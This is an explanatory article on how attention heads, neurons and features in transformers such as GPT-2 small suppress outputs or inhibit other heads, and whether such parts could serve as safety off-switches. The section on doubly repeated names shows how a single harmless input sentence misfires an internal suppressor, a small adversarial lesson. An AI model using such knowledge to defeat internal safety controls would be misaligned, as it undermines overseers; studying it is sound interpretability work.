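# Suppression and inhibition inside transformers as natural off-switches

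## How one part of a transformer can turn another down

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models in use today. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every word that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study what the individual parts of a trained network do, have mostly looked for parts that raise the probability of the right word. They have also repeatedly found parts that have a suppressing effect. Some lower the score of a word the model would otherwise have produced. Others stop a neighbouring part from reading a particular word, make the model less confident overall, or hold back a default response such as a refusal to answer. These parts form during training without anyone designing them.

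A part of a transformer that turns off a known behaviour under a known condition matters for AI safety because engineers might be able to use it as a switch. Whether the parts found so far are switches depends on how they work.

A suppressor is an attention head, neuron or feature (all explained below) that lowers another computation or an output. Its target is whatever it lowers, and its trigger is the condition in the model's activity that makes it act.

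### The parts of the machine

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers often study its smallest member, GPT-2 small, because it is easy to analyze, and much of the evidence on suppression comes from it. GPT-2 small represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and passes that vector through 12 layers.

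Each layer of a transformer reads a token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. Since layers can only add, a later part of the transformer can't delete what an earlier part wrote, but it can add the negative to cancel it or interfere with whatever would have read it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancellation: some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back something close to its negative. They guessed that these parts clear room in the stream for later layers, possibly only in certain contexts.

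Attention heads make up one half of a layer. GPT-2 small has 12 of them per layer, and they move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key") settles where it reads: the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position so far, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. Its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") settles what it writes once it has read. In symbols, a head at position i adds

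Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

to the stream, where xⱼ is the stream at position j, W_OV is a fixed matrix, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ sum to one over j. Suppression can work through either factor. Change the weights and the head reads somewhere else. Leave them alone, but give W_OV the right sign, and the head writes against whatever it reads.

The other half of a layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a function that stays near zero for low inputs and rises for high ones, and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train auxiliary networks to find features, which are directions in the model's activity that each stand for one interpretable concept.

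The model normalises the stream before each half-layer reads it and again before the final output. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Later models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Both methods divide every entry in the vector by the same number.

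After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised stream by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

### What lowering a logit does

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "All's fair in love and" to illustrate a common problem. A model that has just processed "love" may predict "love" again instead of the correct word, "war". Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with invented logits of 4 for "love", 3 for "war" and 1 for "peace". The table gives the resulting probabilities, rounded, and the effect of several changes.

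| Change to the logits | love | war | peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (4, 3, 1) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 off "love" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2 off "love" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 2 off every word | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Every logit halved | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" makes "war" the top prediction, even though the logit of "war" hasn't changed. Subtracting 0.5 leaves "love" ahead. "War" overtakes "love" only when the amount subtracted is more than 1, the original gap between their logits.

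Subtracting the same constant from every word's logit doesn't change the probabilities. The probability of word i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all words j, so subtracting c from every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^(−c), which cancels. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, since the ratio of two words' probabilities is e^(zᵢ − zⱼ). Subtracting 2 from "love" therefore has the same effect as adding 2 to both of the other words, and a contribution is "negative" only relative to some baseline, such as the average logit across the vocabulary or the logit of a specific competing word.

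Most work on suppression uses the logit difference, which is the score of the correct candidate minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures, partly because whatever a component adds to the residual stream translates almost directly into an addition to the logit difference. But it is a weak test of suppression on its own, because it grows whether the right answer's score rises or the wrong one's falls. It can also grow because an experiment damaged the model indiscriminately and lowered a wrong answer's high score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well.

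### Four routes

The most direct way to turn a word down, shown in the table, is for a head or neuron to write a vector that points against the word's direction in the unembedding matrix, which lowers the word's logit. This is output suppression. It acts directly on the word's score at the end of the model and leaves the computation that promoted the word intact. The heads that McDougall and colleagues studied work this way. They lower the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

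*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in a model that places digits in a grid, as in Sudoku. Some of the model's heads each specialise in one region of the grid, such as a column or a box. When a digit already appears in a head's region, the head lowers that digit's logit throughout the region, and it raises the logits of digits that are missing. These heads are in the middle layers, but they can still affect the output because the residual stream carries their contribution to the end.

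A suppressor can also change where another head reads, because attention weights come out of a softmax too. Say a head gives two names equal scores, so its attention splits evenly between them (these numbers are also invented). If an earlier component alters the head's query so that one name's score drops by 2, the split becomes 88 to 12, and the head now copies mostly the other name. This is upstream inhibition, which means stopping or weakening an internal component before it has its effect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found both upstream inhibition and output suppression in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences introduce two people, say Mary and John, then name John again as he hands something over, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Some heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and others lower the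 output scores of the names they attend to.

Attention has been particularly hard for tracing methods to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) holds attention patterns fixed when working out how features affect one another, so its diagrams show what information moved between positions but not why a head read from a particular position. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of features.

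A component can also shrink all the logits at once through normalisation, which divides everything in the stream by the same number. If the component makes the stream larger in a direction that the unembedding matrix mostly ignores, it adds almost nothing to any logit directly but increases the divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that do this in several model families, up to 7 billion parameters. The last row of the table shows an exaggerated version, where "love" drops from 0.71 to 0.55 and the ranking stays the same. This rescaling lowers confidence without changing which word ranks first. It fits neither of the two definitions very well, since it acts at the output but doesn't target a particular word.

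Inhibition cuts a feature off most sharply when the feature has a threshold. In the setup of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature adds up positive and negative inputs from earlier features and stays at zero unless the total clears its threshold. For example, a hypothetical feature with a threshold of 3 and an excitatory input of 5 stays active at 4 if it also receives an inhibitory input of −1. An inhibitory input of −3 brings the total down to 2, so the feature drops to zero, as does everything it would have activated. This too is upstream inhibition, and it is the closest to what people usually mean by a switch. Fully suppressed features are easy to overlook because attribution graphs, the diagrams of which features raised or lowered which others on one prompt, show only active features by default.

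### How researchers find a suppressor

The oldest method, called ablation, is to remove a component and see what changes. The simplest form sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the fact that a name was present but not which name it was. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still warns that zero ablation puts a network into states that never occur in normal use.

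Removing a suppressor raises the output it was suppressing, so removing a head that lowers a correct answer makes the model look better. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can distort a whole analysis, because an account that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to explain all of the model's performance. They call the problem unsolved. A partial remedy is to measure how far the entire output distribution moves in either direction, but this also picks up a lot of irrelevant variation.

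Direct logit attribution measures a component's effect on the logits without removing the component. The final stream is the sum of everything the components wrote, and the unembedding step is a matrix multiplication, so the logits split into one contribution per component. Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix gives the amount the head adds to or subtracts from each word's logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) combines this method with ablation. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name over a repeated one. They then examined that head in the unmodified model. In a model with 160 million parameters, it gave 0.934 of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name and contributed −6.22 to that name's logit. The figures were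 0.336 and −2.10 at 410 million parameters, and 0.527 and −7.27 at 1 billion. The ablation supports the causal claim, while the attention and logit contributions describe how the head acts.

This kind of attribution measures only direct effects. It misses the effect of a head that works by redirecting another head. Stolfo and colleagues stress that it also misses effects that act through normalisation, because it treats the divisor as fixed.

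The logit lens applies the same final step partway through the model. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) ran the stream at intermediate layers of GPT-2 through the unembedding matrix, as though the model ended there, and got readable guesses that gradually settled into the final answer. The lens can show suppression when "love" leads before a certain head acts and falls behind afterwards. The post cautioned that the lens gives only a partial view and may miss information that can't be expressed as a next-word guess.

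The logit lens also assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts, and it recovers meaningful content from earlier layers where the plain logit lens produces noise. It may not help with older models. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the plain lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, so the older GPT-2 results don't obviously need to be redone with the Jacobian lens.

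Path patching is used to find the route an effect travels. Wang and colleagues ran the model on one sentence while feeding in a head's output from another sentence, and they let the substitution reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of particular later heads. A head is an upstream inhibitor if it lowers a name's logit only when the substitution goes through another head's query, and an output suppressor if the effect travels on the direct path to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can distinguish but ordinary patching cannot. In the first, component B passes on what component A does. In the second, A acts on the output by itself, while B reads A and cancels part of the result.

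Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the method into a general test that measures how much of a behaviour a proposed set of paths explains. They tried it on the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, in a small two-layer model. On a scale where 0% means no better than assuming those heads do not matter, the minimal version of the account scored 28.2%, and allowing some additional paths raised the score to 48.6%. Simple accounts of what heads do often leave out a lot, even for well-studied heads in very small models.

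### When a suppressor counts as an off-switch

An off-switch is a suppressor that, when triggered, lowers an identifiable target enough to change what the model does. In the invented example, if the model always outputs the most likely word, subtracting 2 from the score for "love" qualifies and subtracting 0.5 does not. If the model instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, even subtracting 0.5 has a visible effect, because "love" comes up about 59 times in 100 instead of 71. So anyone who claims to have found an off-switch has to specify how the model picks its output.

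A claim of suppression has to name a trigger and a target, and each needs separate evidence. Finding that an attention head lowers a name's logit gives little evidence about when it does so. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also treat the dataset as part of the claim, because a component that behaves one way on a narrow set of sentences may behave quite differently on others.

A suppressor is necessary if the target comes back when the suppressor's triggered output is removed, and sufficient if copying that output into a run without the trigger turns the target down. Researchers test both by patching between matched prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why one result does not imply the other. If either of two suppressors can turn the target down alone, removing one changes nothing, so a test of necessity will miss both. If the two must act together, copying in only one changes nothing, so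 a test of sufficiency will also miss them.

Real models contain many redundant circuits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit able to perform a task, penalising the reuse of connections, and found several working circuits with little overlap. Ablating one circuit can also make another contribute more. Therefore, even if suppression continues after a component is ablated, that component may still cause the suppression in a normal run.

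A good off-switch must be specific as well as strong. A component that strongly lowers "love" but also lowers half the vocabulary is a poor switch for "love". Comparing its effects on the target word and on control words helps test specificity, as does comparing prompts that differ only in the trigger.

Suppressors also differ in how they respond as their trigger grows. Logit subtraction, attention shifts and rescaling all act gradually, and any sudden change in behaviour comes from the last step, when one word becomes more likely than another. A thresholded feature can cut off abruptly inside the model. Averages over many prompts hide this difference, because a suppressor that halves its target every time can produce the same mean as one that removes it completely half the time.

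What remains of the target depends heavily on how it is suppressed. When a component suppresses a word at the output, the computation behind the word is still intact, and a logit lens applied just before that component will often rank the word first. When a head's attention moves off a name, the name is still present at its own position, but that head no longer carries it forward. A feature below its threshold has no downstream effect, though it still receives the inputs that would excite it. In each case the model keeps what it needs to produce the target, and weakening the suppressor or pushing harder in the opposite direction can bring the target back.

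## Heads that stop other heads from reading a repeated name

The best-documented case of upstream inhibition comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end in "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects, and used both orders of the opening names so that position did not reveal the answer.

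Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. These figures compare only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small, 79.7% on similar prompts, apparently because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name is more probable than every other word.

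### From the repeat to the answer

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A label such as 7.3 means head 3 in layer 7, counting both from zero.

The circuit starts at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from there back to the first "John". Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) detect the repetition indirectly. Heads in earlier layers copy onto "went" the information that "John" came just before it, which lets the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally use this to predict that "went" will come next, but here their output indicates the position of the first "John". Together, these heads store at the second "John" the information that the name has occurred before, and where.

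Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry that record to the end of the sentence. The S stands for the subject, John. At the final word, "to", these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and their output goes into the queries of later heads.

The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also work at "to". They attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise those names' scores. The S-inhibition heads make the name movers' queries match "John" poorly, so most of their attention (0.59 on average) goes to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if the regular ones are removed.

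### The evidence for this route

The researchers found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output. They replaced the outputs of heads with outputs from sentences containing three unrelated names. Replacing any of the three name movers along the path to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. The researchers then patched paths to the name movers' queries and identified the four S-inhibition heads. When they replaced all four at once along this path, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They repeated the procedure one step further back and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

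The researchers also tested whether name movers copy names in general. They took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through a name mover's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

With all other heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the account is incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the behaviour. The researchers also couldn't fully explain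 why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### The token signal and the position signal

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use two signals to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, and the position signal carries the location of its first occurrence.

To separate the position signal from the token signal, the researchers replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Swapping the two opening names reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged, because "John" is still the repeated name. Putting new names in the same places keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver reverses both signals. The table shows the resulting logit differences next to the predictions of a formula the researchers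 fitted to them.

| Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Random name | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Reversed | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Original | Reversed | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Random name | Reversed | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The formula is 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T. P is 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is reversed. T works the same way for the token signal and is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal alone halves its preference for "Mary". The formula slightly underestimates the preference for the right name in all six rows, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of that preference does not seem to depend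 on what these four heads write.

The position signal starts with the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their output from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal probably comes from the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads read directly.

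Wang and colleagues guessed that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name. They had ruled out a word's absolute position because adding text to the start of the sentence left the logit difference at 3.57. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that this guess was wrong. They extracted features from the output of the attention layers that contain the induction heads. The three layer 5 features that mattered for the task were all active on repeated names that had earlier come just before or just after the word "and".

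They then tested this without the features. They took sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching in the attention output from these sentences at the second occurrence preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting that output to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% was preserved. So the position signal mostly encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on. This works for a phrase like "Mary and John", but it is much narrower than a general record of where a name occurred.

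### Redirected, not shut down

The S-inhibition heads suppress the name movers' attention to the first "John" but leave their ability to copy names intact. When both signals are reversed, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. Along this route, the score of "John" stays low because the name movers, which would have raised it, attend to something else, and nothing subtracts from the score at the output.

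By the definition used here, the four heads together act as an off-switch on these sentences. Removing their normal signal restores attention to "John", and giving them the opposite signal makes the model prefer the other name. But the effect is graded, since each of the two signals shifts the logit difference by its own amount and their effects roughly add up.

With only two names, it is also hard to tell whether the signal means "avoid John" or "read Mary". Attention weights sum to one, so any attention "John" loses goes to other tokens, and "Mary" is the obvious candidate. Tasks with three or more options can distinguish the two interpretations, and the results described below favour avoidance.

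### When both names are repeated

A repeated name triggers this suppressor. This trigger stands in for a rule closer to "don't name the giver as the recipient". In the original sentences, both always give the same result because the giver is the only person mentioned twice.

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. To check that the extra sentence itself wasn't the problem, they ran a control in which it mentioned John instead. The logit difference was then 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. With both names repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which would steer the name movers away from the right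 answer too.

The suppressor is as strong as before in these sentences, but it also acts on the wrong target. This is a serious weakness in anything meant as a safety switch. A suppressor can look almost perfect on data where its trigger coincides with the condition that matters, but fail when one occurs without the other. Anyone who controls the input can also set off the trigger on purpose, in this case with one harmless sentence. Wang and colleagues got the idea for these sentences from their knowledge of the circuit, although they admit that someone could have found them without it.

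The model still chose correctly about three times in four, so something helps it pick between the two repeats. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested similar sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. With their wording, the logit difference dropped less, to 2.12, and it fell to 1.23 when "Mary" occurred three times. The model reused all the heads of the original circuit. Head 8.6 split its attention about evenly between the two repeated names, while the other three S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to "John". The model also did better when the right name came first in the text. Nainani and colleagues linked this to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appeared first and is one of the early heads that feed the induction heads. If that is correct, the model relies on a bias towards the order of the names in the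 harder sentences, rather than working out who gave the drink.

They also found that the usual way of testing a circuit, running it in isolation, can mislead. With both names repeated, the isolated circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With three mentions of "Mary", it scored 3.17 against 1.23. Isolating the circuit had cut the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats. Those heads could therefore flag only "John", which gave the suppressing heads a clearer signal than they get in the full model. When the researchers restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's score fell to 1.62, below the full model's 2.12.

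### A narrow channel between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined the model's weights to find out how the S-inhibition heads get their signal to the name movers through a residual stream that the rest of the model also uses.

In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but it is built from smaller matrices and can only write in 64 independent directions. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into 64 parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. To measure how strongly one head's output feeds another, the researchers used a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

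‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix that writes, W₂ is the matrix that reads, and the bars mean the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head reads. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The individual parts showed a clear pattern. In head 8.6, one of the 64 parts scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to name mover 9.9, and one or two parts also dominated the other S-inhibition heads.

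To test whether these parts matter, the researchers edited them out of the weights and measured an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the single best-connected part from one head generally lowered the score by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 alone made little difference. In each of the four heads, they also tried keeping only the best-connected part and deleting the other 63. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so these four parts carried nearly half of the inhibition. When they instead kept the part that each head writes most strongly overall, the score was only 0.04, which suggests that most of what an S-inhibition head writes has little to do with inhibition.

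The researchers also controlled the channel directly by replacing a head's entire output with a vector along its inhibition direction and varying the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, name mover 9.9 avoided the name that came first, and at the other end it avoided the name that came second. This happened whichever name was correct, even though the inserted vector contained no information from the sentence. Random heads and other directions did not have this effect. A signal that means "the first one" or "the second one" can work with any names, which may be part of the reason the position signal outweighs the token signal.

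Swapping the contents of the channel between closely matched sentences affected the model's final answer less than it affected where the head read. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference but switched the answer to the other name only 35% of the time. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% and switched 45.1% of answers.

Merullo and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are mainly active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. For example, after "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already named. The researchers based a task on this. The prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, which the model should avoid.

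GPT-2 small got 64% of the three-object prompts right. The researchers raised this to 86% by setting the channel in three of the heads according to the right answer's position in the list. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers had to know the answer's position to choose the setting, so the experiment shows how much the channel can do when it is set correctly from outside the model. The channel's capacity is also limited. Each list position corresponds to its own region of the space spanned by the three directions, and with nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented.

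### The same heads in other tasks

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), had shown that these heads are used for more than sentences about two people. The researchers first found the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, with three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. They then gave the model a task about coloured objects. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

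The circuits for names and colours contained 32 heads in total and shared 25 of them. By comparison, the circuit for a task about choosing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components with the circuit for names. The main difference between the names and the colours was that the inhibition heads did not help with the colours. They were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and replacing their output slightly improved the results. On the colour task, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

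The researchers then forced the inhibition heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and to 93.7% when they also did this to a negative name mover. No answer that had been right became wrong. The name movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. Because there were three options, this is better evidence than the original sentences could give that inhibition heads turn name movers away from what the inhibition heads attend to.

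Here too the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to point the heads. The result still shows that the part that turns attention away works on colours once it has the right input. The model lacked a trigger that could pick out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads may act before the model has worked out which object the question concerns. If so, the heads could not use that information, because a head in layer 12 cannot respond to something the model works out in layer 15.

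### Other model families and larger models

The circuit has become a standard reference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the token and position signals in the four S-inhibition heads as a test case. That makes it more important to know how far the account holds outside GPT-2.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in Pythia, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found S-inhibition heads and name movers in all of them. Removing the S-inhibition heads' input to later heads generally had more than half the effect of removing all input to those later heads. The circuits varied between models. For example, duplicate-token heads played no part in the smallest one. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues found only one inhibition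 head in that model, but it too sent its signal mainly through a single direction.

Labels such as "S-inhibition head" can make a head's role seem more certain than the evidence supports. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work out the roles of heads in six published circuits, then checked cases where it disagreed with the human researchers. One head in the smallest Pythia circuit was labelled a "previous-token head", yet in ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also found signs that the agent's language model had memorised published results for at least one of the tasks, so an AI system that appears to rediscover a circuit as famous as this one may be recalling it.

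The most direct challenge to a universal circuit is *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026), which tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters on the same task. The companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), describes the method. A screen selects heads by where they attend, and the researcher then zeroes the selected group and compares the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers. The group that mattered most differed between models: S-inhibition heads in OLMo, heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, and name movers in OLMoE.

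This doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues outright, because S-inhibition heads can contribute to a model's answer without being the most important group. Tigges and colleagues also traced the path from one head to another, whereas the 2026 study picked heads by their attention patterns, and a head that attends to the repeated name may not be suppressing anything. But a map of these heads in one model evidently can't be used for another, even one of similar size. Anyone who wanted to use them as a control point would have to find and test them in each model. The largest model in any of these comparisons, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, which is small by current standards.

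## Heads that lower a word the model is about to copy

In the sentences about Mary and John, two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, push the model towards the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from either head to the logits, the model's preference for "Mary" increased, so both heads normally reduce it. These negative name movers resemble the name movers but lower the scores of the names they attend to. When the researchers ran names through each head's OV circuit with the sign flipped, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads lower the scores of names in general.

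Training adjusts a model to predict well, so a head that works against the right answer is puzzling. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model lowers its probability for a name from 0.99 to 0.90. If the name is right, the loss rises by about 0.1. If another word is right and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the loss falls by about 2.3.

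McDougall and colleagues offered a more specific explanation in a 2023 preprint, revised and published in 2024. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's web training data, and concluded that one rule explains most of the head's behavior on that text.

### Copy suppression in three steps

The rule, called copy suppression, has three steps. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. Head 10.7 attends from the current position to that earlier appearance. It then writes a vector that points against the token's direction in the unembedding matrix, which lowers the token's logit.

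One of their examples from web text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the next word is "passwords". The earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, and head 10.7 attends to the first "Adobe" and reduces that prediction. Another example mentions a tourist area in Beijing and continues "A university in". The earlier layers predict "Beijing", but the right word is "Northeastern". In a blog post accompanying the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 small without head 10.7 completes "All's fair in love and" with "love".

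In the name sentences, the copied word happens to be right. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and "Mary" already appears in the text, so head 10.7 lowers it. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-mover output that the negative heads received with output from sentences containing unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend to "Mary" much more than to "John". After the substitution, the difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Neither head needs information about who gives and who receives.

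To see how common the pattern is, the researchers removed head 10.7 and looked for the places in OpenWebText where the loss rose most. They sampled from the top 5% of these, which account for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions just before head 10.7, according to the logit lens.
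- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens that the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled cases met all three. The head acts mainly by output suppression. Cutting its direct path to the logits raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while cutting all its indirect paths through later components raised it by 0.0016.

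### What the weights show

Examples cover only the words that happen to occur in them. A head's weights are fixed, so McDougall and colleagues could check the rule for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by multiplying matrices together. For the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, they computed

W_U × W_OV × E

Here E contains each token's vector after the model's first MLP, W_OV is the head's output matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The researchers used these vectors because later layers seem to rely on them rather than on the raw input embeddings. When they deleted the raw embeddings from the stream after the first MLP, the average loss even fell, from 3.047 to 3.044.

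The product is a table with one row and one column per token. The column for "love" lists how much the head would add to every token's logit if it attended only to "love". Its entry in the row for "love", which lies on the table's diagonal, is the head's effect on "love" itself. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative out of 50,257, which would happen by chance for about one token in 5,000. For 98.86% of tokens, it was in the lowest 5%.

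The pattern also holds in real text, where the position the head reads contains more than one token's worth of information. McDougall and colleagues looked at the cases in OpenWebText where head 10.7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token. In 78.24% of them, that token was one of the ten the head lowered most.

Many of the tokens that the head suppresses least are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". In 42% of the attention cases, the head lowered the attended token strongly but lowered another token even more. Plurals, capitals, verb forms and fragments of the same word accounted for 90% of these cases. When the head attends to "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" most. The researchers suggest that the head suppresses a word along with its close relatives, rather than one exact token.

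The QK circuit determines where the head attends. For this the researchers computed

W_U × W_QK × E

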